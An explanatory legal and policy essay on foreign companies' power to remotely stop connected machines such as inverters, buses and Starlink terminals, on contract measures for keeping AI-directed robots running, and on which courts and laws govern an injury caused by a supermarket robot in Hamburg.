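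Deye therefore seems to have acted on its own authority, in a dispute over who could sell its products and where. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye, although the message on the inverters' screens mentioned Sol-Ark. Sol-Ark offered to sell the owners replacements at a reduced price.

Norway's best-known case is a 2025 test by Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo. Ruter took a new bus made by the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch bus into a mountain to test them in isolation. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the controls for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could use this link to stop the bus, but it did not do so in this case. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air. A British investigation reached a similar conclusion about Yutong's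 buses in January 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

These tests show what Yutong could do, which is enough reason to secure the buses. They are not evidence that Yutong has ever stopped a bus or plans to.

The United States acted on a similar fear in July 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises wireless equipment, added foreign-produced inverters and "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. New models of listed equipment cannot be authorised without an exemption. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes official findings that foreign firms could turn off inverters and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". An FCC fact sheet (2026) defines the robots as mobile ones, such as humanoids and four-legged machines.

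If the supermarket were in Virginia, a new robot from Osaka might therefore need an exemption from the Department of War, even though Japan is an American ally. Robots that are already authorised can still receive certain software updates, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Allowing these updates is sensible because they fix security holes, but it also leaves foreign makers a way to access robots already in use.

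### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, an American company, has provided Ukraine with its Starlink satellite internet service since Russia's invasion in 2022. *Russian drones use Starlink* reports that SpaceX restricted access by location and took steps to stop Ukraine's military from using Starlink with drones. The Ukrainian government depended on a private foreign company that both supplied the connection and set the rules for using it.

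Russian forces obtained Starlink terminals on the black market. In January 2026 Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines after it began fitting terminals to drones on a large scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Ukraine's defence minister asked SpaceX to block these terminals. On 1 February the company shut down every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a government list, according to Newser's *Musk's Starlink Cut Leaves Russian Forces Scrambling* (2026). Owners could register their terminals through a Ukrainian military system or Diia, Kolomychenko (2026) reports. SpaceX and the ministry also set a maximum speed for terminals, presumably to catch any flying on drones.

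A Ukrainian officer quoted in Post's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (2026) said that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. The loss of Starlink may not explain all of this, because Russian troops were also losing access to the messaging app Telegram. Kolomychenko argues that Russia can replace both services, and the officer expected it to expand its own alternatives eventually.

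SpaceX could have cut off unregistered terminals earlier, but Ukraine had many more of them than Russia did. In February 2024 a Ukrainian minister warned that a cut-off near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). With the list, SpaceX could tell permitted users from the rest.

A robot provider would need something similar. If a German inspector asks the US company to stop one faulty robot, the company should be able to find it by serial number. Otherwise the company may have to choose between stopping every shop's robots and doing nothing.

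### Three disputes over Microsoft's services

These disputes show how a large cloud provider behaves when a newspaper, a foreign government or its own government gives it a reason to cut off someone's service, although none of them involved a robot.

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* alleged that an Israeli defence ministry unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft hired a law firm, which found evidence supporting parts of the story. By 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft had told the ministry it would disable some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft checked only its own business records, because it does not read customers' files in such investigations. The US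 company controlling the machine could notice misuse more easily because it receives live video.

In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, because the EU had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara complained of a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to S&P Global, and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice, before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reports.

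Microsoft does business in India, and a case in an Indian court was apparently enough pressure to get this result without India having to enter a foreign data centre. The refinery cut its output around this time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and the loss of ships, so the episode does not show that losing cloud software stopped any machinery.

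The third dispute began on 6 February 2025, when President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. JusticeInfo reports that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

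Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, when he told British MPs that the decision was made by the ICC, "not Microsoft" (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Microsoft's original statement could still be true, because a company can keep serving an organisation while cutting off one person in it, but Khan lost his account either way.

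### Will they stop too little or too much?

People worry that a company abroad will fail to stop a dangerous machine, or will stop one that is needed. There is good evidence for the first worry. Ukraine and SpaceX took about two years after the minister's warning to find a workable way to cut off Russian terminals, and Microsoft took seven weeks to act on a detailed newspaper report. A provider that stops a machine loses revenue and may anger innocent customers. If a German inspector calls the company in Virginia after the accident, it must also decide whether the call is genuine and whether its model is at fault.

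The second worry became an international issue in June 2026, when G7 leaders discussed American AI amid fears of what Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) called a "kill switch". In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) says he thinks the fears are overblown. He describes the Anthropic order as a hasty response to an alleged security flaw, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. Milward likewise told MPs that Microsoft would not have a business for long if it willingly cut off its customers.

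Both arguments are reasonable about deliberate coercion, but a robot's owner also has to plan for clumsy decisions. European customers lost Anthropic's models without anyone threatening Europe. Milward's point about willing cut-offs also does little to reassure a customer whose provider faces penalties for continuing to serve it. Reiners himself wants the US government to guarantee access, and reports that the EU's top digital official asked for such guarantees and returned without them.

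For the Hamburg robot, stopping too late is worse than stopping unnecessarily. Staff can put juice on shelves by hand, so an unnecessary stop is inconvenient and costs the supermarket some money. If the robot fails to stop in time, a customer could lose a finger. The emergency button protects people near one robot, but only the US company can quickly stop a faulty model in every shop that uses it, so the supermarket should want the company to keep that power.

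Denmark had 262 Yutong buses when Ruter published its findings, according to RSIS, and stopping them all during the morning rush would strand thousands of people. A shutdown at a hospital or on an electricity network would do even more harm. The owners of these systems have good reason to pay for backups that a shop could do without, even if the backups make it harder for the provider to intervene.

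### How to keep a machine running

| Measure | Helps when | Fails when | Can the provider still stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy of the model | The link fails or the account closes | The copy itself is faulty | No, unless the copy needs regular renewal |
| Software escrow | The provider goes bankrupt | Nobody can run the released software | Yes, until the release |
| Second provider | One company withdraws | Both must obey the same order | Only if the second provider agrees |
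| Notice period | The provider changes its plans | The law requires an immediate stop | Yes, if the contract exempts dangerous use |
| Domestic hosting | The link abroad fails | A foreign company still controls the software | Yes |

**A local copy** of the model shifts the most control. It runs on the robot or on a computer in the shop, so closing an account in Virginia has no immediate effect. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's Azure Local can run disconnected for a time for certain kinds of work. Reiners points to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, which offer independence from American providers at a low price. Once an owner has such a copy, its developer cannot recall it, even if the owner uses it to build weapons.

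A permit that expires is a possible compromise. Suppose the local model renews a 30-day permit every day that it has a connection. If the US company refuses to renew it, the supermarket has up to 30 days to find a replacement, but a criminal with the same robot could also keep using it for up to 30 days. A shorter permit stops misuse sooner but gives honest customers less time, so a company should set the period according to how much harm the machine could do.

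Ruter's approach suits machines that can already work without a link. The Yutong bus has only one route between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can block that route with a firewall. Ruter can also delay updates to inspect them, which gives it a chance to reject a shutdown command but also holds up urgent safety fixes. The Hamburg supermarket could delay updates to the robot's onboard software in the same way, but it could not block the link to Virginia.

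In **software escrow**, a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if certain events occur, such as the provider's bankruptcy. For an AI-directed robot, the deposit must include the model's weights, the programs that connect it to the robot, and instructions for running both. The supermarket also needs suitable computers and somebody who knows how to use them. It should have an expert rebuild the system from the deposit once a year, because missing parts go unnoticed until someone tries to use it.

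The release conditions determine who has control. If any suspension triggers a release, a customer suspended for misuse could collect the model the next day. The contract should exclude suspensions for misuse and let an arbitrator settle disputes quickly. It should also name an escrow agent outside the United States, though American export rules may still apply to the escrowed copy.

**A second provider** is quicker to use than escrow if the supermarket has already tested the other model on its robot. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers for switching, which makes it cheaper for the supermarket to move its data but doesn't give it the right to take the US company's model. Two American providers offer little protection against American sanctions, since both would have to obey them.

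A justified stop can also fail because the customer moves to a competitor. After Microsoft disabled the Israeli ministry's services, the ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a rival cloud. Robot companies could agree to warn one another about dangerous customers, but they would need a fair way to correct mistakes, because one false accusation could cut a customer off from all of them.

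**Notice periods** work best against commercial decisions. A contract could require the US company to give 90 days' notice before it retires a model or leaves the German market. Such notice would have given Deye's customers time to argue their case. A notice period cannot keep a service running when the law requires the company to stop it, and it should not protect a customer who is using a robot to hurt people. When a government orders a stop, the provider can promise to tell the customer as soon as the law allows and to challenge the order if it is doubtful. Milward said Microsoft was prepared to defend government customers in American courts, but a supermarket would have to negotiate for such a promise.

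**Domestic hosting** does not necessarily give a country control, because who owns and operates a data centre matters more for continuity than where it is. Milward reassured MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels", meaning they will stay in the country. But some of the storage in the Israeli case was in the Netherlands, and an American company still disabled services there. *Kill switch and catch-up* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the EU and Britain introduced a wave of measures in 2026 to build up their own technology.

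Hosting the model in Frankfurt would still help the German inspector. Officers with the right legal authority could enter the building and have the server disconnected. They would find it much harder to keep the service running against the US company's wishes, because they might need its passwords, licence keys and engineers.

The Hamburg supermarket needs only an inexpensive arrangement. Its contract should let the US company stop the robot immediately if it is dangerous, require the company to give notice before stopping it for commercial reasons, and name a person who can act on a German authority's request at any hour. The supermarket can keep enough staff on call to fill the shelves by hand when the robot is stopped or breaks down.

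## Choosing the court and the law after an injury

The Hamburg customer wants €200,000, and the supermarket, the Osaka company, the US company and the Manila contractor may each owe some of it. The customer's lawyer must first find a court with jurisdiction over these companies, then work out which country's law that court will apply. For a local shopper, a court in Hamburg can hear all four claims and will normally apply German law to each.

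### Suing a company based in the EU

The main rules for European defendants are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), usually called Brussels I. A claimant can sue a company in the member state where it is domiciled, so the customer can sue the supermarket in Germany. German disputes over more than €10,000 generally go to a regional court, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Which country's court is responsible?*. The customer may choose the court for the supermarket's registered office or the one for the place of the wrongful act, but here both are in Hamburg.

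The customer has a wider choice if the defendant is in another member state. Suppose the robot came from a company in Milan that builds its machines in Bratislava. The customer could sue in Italy, and Article 7(2) also allows a claim in "the place where the harmful event occurred". The EU's Court of Justice decided in 1976 that this phrase covers both the place of the damage and the place of the event that caused it. The Court let a Dutch nursery choose between the two after a French mine discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged the nursery's plants.

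Fossati, in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, explains how later cases apply this to products. The damage occurs where the product first does harm in normal use, here Hamburg. The event that causes it happens where the company made the product, here Bratislava. The second rule comes from the case of an Austrian who bought a German-made bicycle in Austria and fell off it in Germany. He wanted to sue in Austria, but the Court held that the place of manufacture counted.

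The customer's home address therefore doesn't determine which courts can hear the case. A visitor from Vienna who was injured in the supermarket could sue the Milan company in Hamburg, Italy or Slovakia, but not in Vienna just because the medical bills arrived there.

### Suing the Japanese, American and Philippine companies

Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU to each country's own rules. In Germany, the most useful rule is section 32 of the code of civil procedure, which gives jurisdiction over wrongful acts to the court for the district where the act took place. The e-Justice guide describes how this rule divides cases among German courts, but judges also use it to decide whether Germany can hear a case at all. According to a German government text reproduced by Global NAPs, section 32 can give German courts jurisdiction over some cases with a foreign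 element if they have a sufficient connection to Germany.

An injury in a Hamburg shop easily provides that connection. German courts treat a wrongful act as taking place both where the defendant acted and where the victim was hurt, so the customer doesn't have to show that the US company did anything in Germany. At this stage the customer only has to allege facts that would make the company liable if true, and the court decides at trial whether they are.

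Without section 32, the customer might have to sue the supermarket and the Osaka company in separate courts. Brussels I lets a claimant sue several connected defendants together where one of them is domiciled, but Loyens & Loeff's *European Commission issues its report on the application of the Brussels I* notes that this rule doesn't cover defendants outside the EU. The customer therefore can't sue the Osaka company in Hamburg based on the supermarket's presence there alone.

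As a fallback, section 23 in Germany allows some claims against foreign defendants because they own assets in the country. These national rules may change. The European Commission considered extending Brussels I to companies outside the EU in its 2025 review of the regulation, according to the blog Conflict of Laws. In November 2025 the EU's justice commissioner promised to "prioritise the revision" of the regulation, according to Agence Europe's *High-Level Forum on Justice for Growth*. A German article, *Brussels I bis extendenda est?*, notes that an extension would make the co-defendant rule available but could remove section 23. Losing section 23 would hurt claimants injured outside Germany more than the Hamburg customer, who doesn't need it.

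The customer could instead sue the US company in the United States, where litigants can usually demand far more of each other's documents. But American courts can dismiss a case better suited to another country's courts, and a Virginia judge might apply German law anyway, because Virginia's rules call for the law of the place of injury. The customer can also keep the case in Hamburg and still seek American documents, because a federal statute lets American courts order people to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The better reason to sue in Virginia is that the company's money is there, and a German judgment does not take effect in the United States automatically.

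### Which country's law applies?

A Hamburg judge finds the applicable law in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. Under the general rule in Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, even if the cause or indirect consequences of the damage are elsewhere. For a personal injury, that is the country where the person was hurt. If the injured person and the defendant both live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can depart from either rule if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country.

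Claims about products follow a ladder in Article 5. The judge goes down these steps and stops at the first country where the product was on the market:

1. the country where the injured person normally lives
2. the country where the buyer acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred

A maker that could not reasonably foresee sales of that type of product in the chosen country can rely on its home law instead. The Osaka company can't use this exception if it supplied its robots to German shops. It might be able to use it if it had sold only in Japan and a trader had shipped a used robot to Hamburg without its knowledge.

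For a customer who lives in Hamburg, the result is the same for every defendant:

| Defendant | Why a Hamburg court can hear the claim | Applicable law |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | It is based in Germany (Brussels I) | German, under the general rule |
| Osaka company | The injury happened in Hamburg (section 32) | German, under the product ladder |
| US company | The injury happened in Hamburg (section 32) | German, under either rule |
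| Manila contractor | The injury happened in Hamburg (section 32) | German, under the general rule |

German law then determines who is liable, how much they owe, who has the burden of proof, when the claim expires, and whether a company must pay for a contractor's mistakes. The customer would not have to prove Philippine law to claim against the Manila firm.

### When the injured person is a tourist

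The two rules can select different countries' laws when the injured person lives elsewhere. Suppose the robot injures a visitor from Toronto. German law governs the visitor's claim against the supermarket because the injury happened in Germany. But if the Osaka company also sells the robot in Ontario, the first step of the ladder points to Ontario law for the claim against the company. The Hamburg court might then have to apply two countries' laws to the same injury. The judge could avoid this by finding that the whole accident was manifestly more closely connected with Germany, which seems reasonable for a bystander who never bought the robot.

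It is harder to tell which rule covers the claim against the US company, because Rome II doesn't define a product. Fossati argues that the ladder now covers defective AI systems, since the EU's new product liability directive defines products to include software. He also notes that when AI is part of another product, it is unclear whether the software must be on the market in a country or only the hardware. If Ontario's shops use the same robot with a different company's model, the visitor and the US company could argue for months over whether the hardware alone is enough.

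As machines take over from people, more cases may fall under Rome II's ladder of rules for product liability instead of its general rule. Lafuente Sánchez expects automated vehicles to shift cross-border claims from the driver's fault to the producer's liability.

The EU has no special rule for AI here. The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) calls it "difficult to assess" whether that regulation, known as Rome II, needs AI rules.

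### Foreign safety rules as evidence

Under Article 17, a judge applying German law must still take account of the safety rules in force when and where the event that gave rise to the liability occurred, even if that was in another country. The judge considers these rules "as a matter of fact" and only as far as is appropriate, so they serve as evidence in assessing the defendant's conduct and don't replace German law.

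Suppose a Philippine rule limits remote workers to eight-hour shifts, and the worker was in the eleventh hour of a shift when the arm moved. A German judge could treat the breach as a sign of carelessness. The article can also help a defendant. If the contractor had followed every Philippine rule on training, it could ask the judge to consider that.

But showing that a country had no relevant rule should not help a company much. If Virginia does not require companies to test retrained models, the US company can truthfully claim that it broke no local safety rule. It still knew that its model was moving a robot arm among shoppers in Hamburg, so German law can require it to take care not to injure them.

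### A robot in Texas with a model in Germany

In the reverse case, a robot in a Houston supermarket injures a local shopper, and a German company runs the robot's model in Frankfurt. A US state court can hear any kind of claim against a company that is "at home" in the state, which usually means incorporated or headquartered there. The German company is not at home in Texas, so the shopper must show that it deliberately did business in Texas and that the claim arises out of or relates to that business. This test comes from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.

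In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that New Jersey could not hear a case brought by Robert Nicastro, who had lost four fingers there to a metal-cutting machine made by J. McIntyre, a British company. An independent distributor in Ohio had sold the machine. McIntyre's staff had attended American trade shows, but never in New Jersey, and at most four of its machines had reached the state. Four of the six judges thought the company had to target New Jersey itself, not just the United States as a whole. The other two relied on the small number of sales and declined to make a broad new rule.

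Ten years later, all eight justices who took part ruled against Ford in cases about crashes in Montana and Minnesota. Ford sold, advertised and serviced the same models in both states, but argued that its business there had not caused the claims because it had first sold these particular cars elsewhere. Only five justices joined the opinion holding that a claim can "relate to" a company's business in a state even if that business did not cause it.

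*Nicastro* gives the German company its best defence. If the company only sells access to its model to a robot maker in Ohio, it can argue that the maker chose to send the robot to Texas. But J. McIntyre, the manufacturer in *Nicastro*, had no control over its machine after the sale, whereas the German company receives pictures from Houston and sends back movement commands many times a minute. This makes it much harder to argue that its connection with Texas is accidental. If the company also advertises to Texan shops and maintains their robots, the shopper's case is stronger still under *Ford*.

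The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar situation in 2023, when it allowed the state to sue Volkswagen and Audi in Texas. The companies had developed emissions-cheating software in Germany and arranged for dealers to install it in Texan cars after their sale. The state could sue even though the companies' campaign was nationwide, because they had reached into Texas to alter machines that were already there. A company that directs a robot in another country reaches into that country in the same way, and does so continuously.

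A 2025 ruling on an online service supports the same conclusion. A Californian accused Shopify, a Canadian company that handles payments for online shops, of placing tracking files on his phone while he was in California. Shopify argued that it had not targeted California because it treated shoppers everywhere alike. The federal appeals court for the western states let the case go ahead, deciding that a company can be sued in a state even if it did not single out that state.

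That decision does not bind courts in Texas, and it concerned privacy, not physical injury. The federal appeals court that covers Texas has been stricter about websites. In 2021 it refused to let a libel case against the news site HuffPost go ahead in Texas, although Texans could read the site and buy goods through it. A robot's controller has a stronger link to Texas than a website's owner, because it does more than publish something for Texans to find. I expect a Texas court would accept the case unless the German company could show that it did not know where the robot was.

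### When an American court may decline

A court with jurisdiction may still dismiss a case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* if a court elsewhere is available and much more suitable. The leading US Supreme Court case, from 1981, followed an air crash in Scotland that killed Scottish passengers. Their representatives sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, partly because the law there was more favourable. The Court allowed the dismissal, holding that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's, and that less favourable law abroad is not normally a reason to keep the case.

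This is a serious risk for the Hamburg customer if they sue in Virginia, but a small one for the Houston shopper, because the injury, the robot and most witnesses are in Texas. A Texas statute also bars state courts from dismissing a Texas resident's injury claim on this ground. The German company may be able to move the case to a federal court, where that statute doesn't apply, but the shopper's residence would still weigh heavily against dismissal.

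The shopper could also sue in Germany, where the company is domiciled. A German court could not decline the case as inconvenient, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that Brussels I doesn't allow it. However, under Rome II the judge would normally apply Texan law, and as Fossati notes, the EU's product liability rules do not apply when the law of a non-EU country governs the case. The judge could refuse to award excessive punitive damages, which some American courts grant to punish a defendant.

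### Where does a remote act happen?

Lawyers were asking where liability lies for cross-border injuries before AI models directed robots. In *Telemedicine and Robotics in the Conflict of Laws*, George (2006) relays a summary of an article by Bernard Dickens and Rebecca Cook, who asked whether a practitioner who negligently treats a patient in another jurisdiction is liable in the practitioner's jurisdiction, the patient's or both.

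The place of injury is enough to give the Hamburg customer a court and a law, so they can usually ignore the question. It becomes important when a European defendant's acts are spread over several countries. Suppose the model's provider is based in Dublin, developed the model in Lyon, runs it on a server in Frankfurt and hires remote workers in Gdańsk. There are at least five candidates for the place of the act:

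| Place | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Server (Frankfurt) | The computer there produces the command | The provider can move the work to another server in seconds |
| Development site (Lyon) | A design fault begins there | Several teams in different countries may have built the model |
| Provider's base (Dublin) | The company decides there to offer the service | The people who made the mistake may be elsewhere |
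| Worker's desk (Gdańsk) | A person acts where their hands are | It doesn't work when no human was involved |
| Machine (Hamburg) | The arm's movement is the harmful event | It merges the act with the damage |

Fossati, drawing on earlier work by Cappiello, suggests that the places where developers created the algorithm, produced the software and assembled it with the hardware could all count. He also sees a case for counting the place where the provider is based, because the new product liability directive treats an AI provider as a manufacturer. In a 2012 case on online advertising, the Court of Justice similarly looked to the advertiser's place of business, where the advertiser decided to display the advertisement, and rejected the server's location as too uncertain.

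It is also unclear whether one participant's act counts against another. If the worker in Gdańsk pushed the joystick the wrong way, the customer might want to sue the Dublin provider in Poland. In 2013 the Court refused to let a claimant sue a company in a place where only another participant had acted. The result might be different for a contractor working under the provider's instructions. Höll's *Prozessuale Handlungsortzurechnung* examines this problem through investment offences in which several people share the work.

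Each extra place where the harmful act is held to have happened, such as Lyon or Gdańsk, gives the defendant another court in which it can sue first. A claimant who can already sue in Hamburg may not care about the extra courts. But a company can ask a court to declare that it owes nothing, and the Court of Justice has accepted that it may do so where the harmful act took place. Under Brussels I, a second court must then wait while the first decides whether it has jurisdiction. If development counts as the harmful act, the Dublin provider could go to a French court before the customer sues, and the Hamburg case would have to wait.

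The choice also affects Article 17, because a judge has to know where the event took place to know which local safety rules to consider. Polish rules on shifts are relevant if it took place at the worker's desk, and German rules on robots near shoppers are relevant if it took place at the machine.

The best choice for the place of the act seems to depend on what went wrong. A worker who steers the arm acts at their desk, and a company that releases a faulty model acts where it decides to release it. The server's location is the worst choice, because the company's customers and workers may not know which server is in use. Treating the machine's location as the place of the act adds little, because the law already counts it as the place of the damage.

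Fossati would prefer new rules based on a single place, and favours the injured person's habitual residence over a more flexible test of where the damage had its greatest impact. A residence rule makes sense for a chatbot that harms someone online, where even the place of damage can be hard to find, but that place is rarely in doubt when a robot injures someone. The rule would also let the visitor from Toronto sue a Hamburg supermarket in Canada, if Canada adopted it.

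### What contracts can and cannot settle

The companies can agree among themselves where to resolve disputes over who pays. A forum clause names the court for future disputes, and an arbitration clause sends them to private arbitrators. Under Brussels I, a written agreement to use a member state's courts is normally binding and excludes other courts, even if neither company is European. Rome II lets businesses choose in advance which law will govern non-contractual claims between them, provided they negotiate the choice freely.

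None of this binds the customer, who signed nothing. Under Rome II, a choice of law "shall not prejudice the rights of third parties", so the US company can't answer the customer's claim by producing a contract with the supermarket that names Virginia's courts. A sign at the supermarket's entrance naming those courts wouldn't help either, because under the German code an agreement on jurisdiction with an ordinary consumer generally has to be express, in writing and made after the dispute has arisen. After the accident, the customer is free to accept arbitration if it offers a quicker payment.

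An American shopper may have less protection, because someone who seems to be a bystander may already have agreed to a contract. In 2024 Disney tried to send a lawsuit over a death at a Florida restaurant to arbitration, partly because the dead woman's husband had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the attempt after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. If a Houston shopper uses the supermarket's loyalty app, the supermarket's lawyers will probably check whether the app's terms cover the injury claim.

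The supermarket faces a different risk, that a court and arbitrators will disagree about what caused the injury. Suppose a Hamburg court finds that the model caused it, the supermarket pays the customer the full €200,000, and its contract sends any claim against the US company to arbitration in New York. The arbitrators might blame the robot's force limiter instead, leaving the supermarket to bring a new claim against the Osaka company. German procedure lets the supermarket formally notify the US company of the customer's lawsuit, so that the court's main findings bind the US company in a later German case. But arbitrators may not have to follow those findings unless the companies have agreed that they must.

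Before the robot arrives, the supermarket should negotiate a contractual exception for injuries to other people, so that it can claim reimbursement in whichever court hears the injured person's case. The Osaka company and the Manila contractor should both accept this term, because an exception in only one contract would still leave the supermarket arguing about the same accident in several courts.

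## Proving who must pay for the injury

The Hamburg customer can sue all four companies in Hamburg under German law, but still has to show that at least one of them owes the €200,000. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Negligence law makes people and companies pay for injuries they carelessly cause, whether or not they made the product. The customer can rely on both in one lawsuit.

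### The law from 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote on the German version for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The German details in this section come from the government's February bill (Bundesregierung, 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law's final wording may differ, but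 the directive leaves member states little freedom to be stricter or looser.

The Hamburg robot reached the market on 25 January 2027, so the new law covers it. An identical robot sold in November 2026 would still fall under the old law, even if it injured somebody in 2030.

The new directive covers software even if the customer only uses it through the cloud. The US company therefore counts as a manufacturer, although the supermarket never receives a copy of the model.

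The Osaka company may also have to pay for a fault in the US company's model. The directive extends a manufacturer's liability to defective components, including any "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The manufacturer is liable only if it supplied the component or agreed to its connection. The Osaka company has agreed if it sells the robot as working with the US company's model, but not if it only provided an interface that any model could use or recommended a few brands. Without that agreement, the customer would have to claim against the US company for the model's faults.

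Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service that is still within the manufacturer's control. For example, if the US company retrains its model in February and the new version causes the customer's injury in March, neither company can escape liability by showing that the robot was safe in January.

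### What the customer has to prove

The customer must prove the injury, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. An unsafe robot is still defective if a sign tells shoppers to keep clear of it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

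An injury alone does not prove a defect. A customer who pushes a hand under a descending crate might be hurt by a robot that is as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. If the robot was defective but the customer was also careless, the court can reduce the compensation.

German courts usually require a high degree of certainty, which is difficult to reach when the cause lies inside an AI model. The directive makes this easier with several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

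| What the customer can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant ignored an order to disclose evidence | A defect |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use | A defect |
| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause such injuries | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

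The first presumption is especially useful across borders, because the Hamburg judge can presume a defect if the US company ignores an order to hand over its logs from Virginia. The customer first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the judge must protect trade secrets. The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the customer sues only a German dealer that has no access to the logs, the judge can't presume a defect from the dealer's failure to produce them. The customer therefore has a good reason to name the US company as a defendant, even if somebody else will end up paying.

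Under the last presumption, the customer does not have to explain how the model works. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but the test can be easier to meet against some defendants than others. Suppose experts put the chance that the model was at fault at 40%, that the force limiter was at fault at 30%, and that the robot had no defect at 30%. The customer could not show that the model was probably defective. But the Osaka company is responsible for defects anywhere in the robot, including the model, and the chance of such a defect is 70%.

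Evidence from other shops may help too. The directive's preamble would let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Robots running the same version of a model arguably belong to the same series. A later update is weaker evidence, because an improvement does not in itself mean the earlier version was defective.

The customer has three years to sue under the product liability rules, counting from the day they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. For negligence, the three years normally run from the end of the year in which that day falls. If the customer learns all of this on 15 March 2027, the product liability claim expires in March 2030 and the negligence claim at the end of 2030.

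### Who answers for a manufacturer outside the EU

Under the directive, the customer can also sue somebody inside the EU. If a German dealer imported the robot, the dealer is liable as if it had made the robot itself, including when the defect comes from a faulty model in Virginia. The Osaka company's authorised representative is also liable, even if it only kept documents and answered officials' letters.

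If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, a company that stores and ships the robot for the manufacturer can be liable. As a last resort, a distributor becomes liable if the customer cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor does not name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

It is less clear who is liable for the model when the US company sells access to it directly, since there may be no importer. The directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate for "specified tasks". Read literally, this definition could include the Dublin office that the US company appoints to receive orders for evidence, which could make that office liable for the injury. The preamble gives product safety tasks as its example, so a court might read the definition more narrowly.

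### Three versions of the accident

Suppose the Osaka company sells the robot as working with the US company's model, and a German dealer imports it. The customer's case then depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who is liable as maker or importer | Who may be liable for carelessness | What the customer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose a bad movement | Osaka company, US company, dealer | US company, if it tested the model poorly | The movement was less safe than the public may expect |
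| The Manila worker gave wrong advice | The same three, if the robot lacked a reasonable safeguard | Worker, Manila contractor, perhaps the US company and supermarket | The missing safeguard, or the worker's carelessness |
| The link failed and the robot did not stop safely | Osaka company, dealer, perhaps the US company | Osaka company, or the supermarket if it ignored warnings | The arm kept moving dangerously after the link failed |

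In each version, the customer must also prove the injury and its cause, with the help of any presumption that applies.

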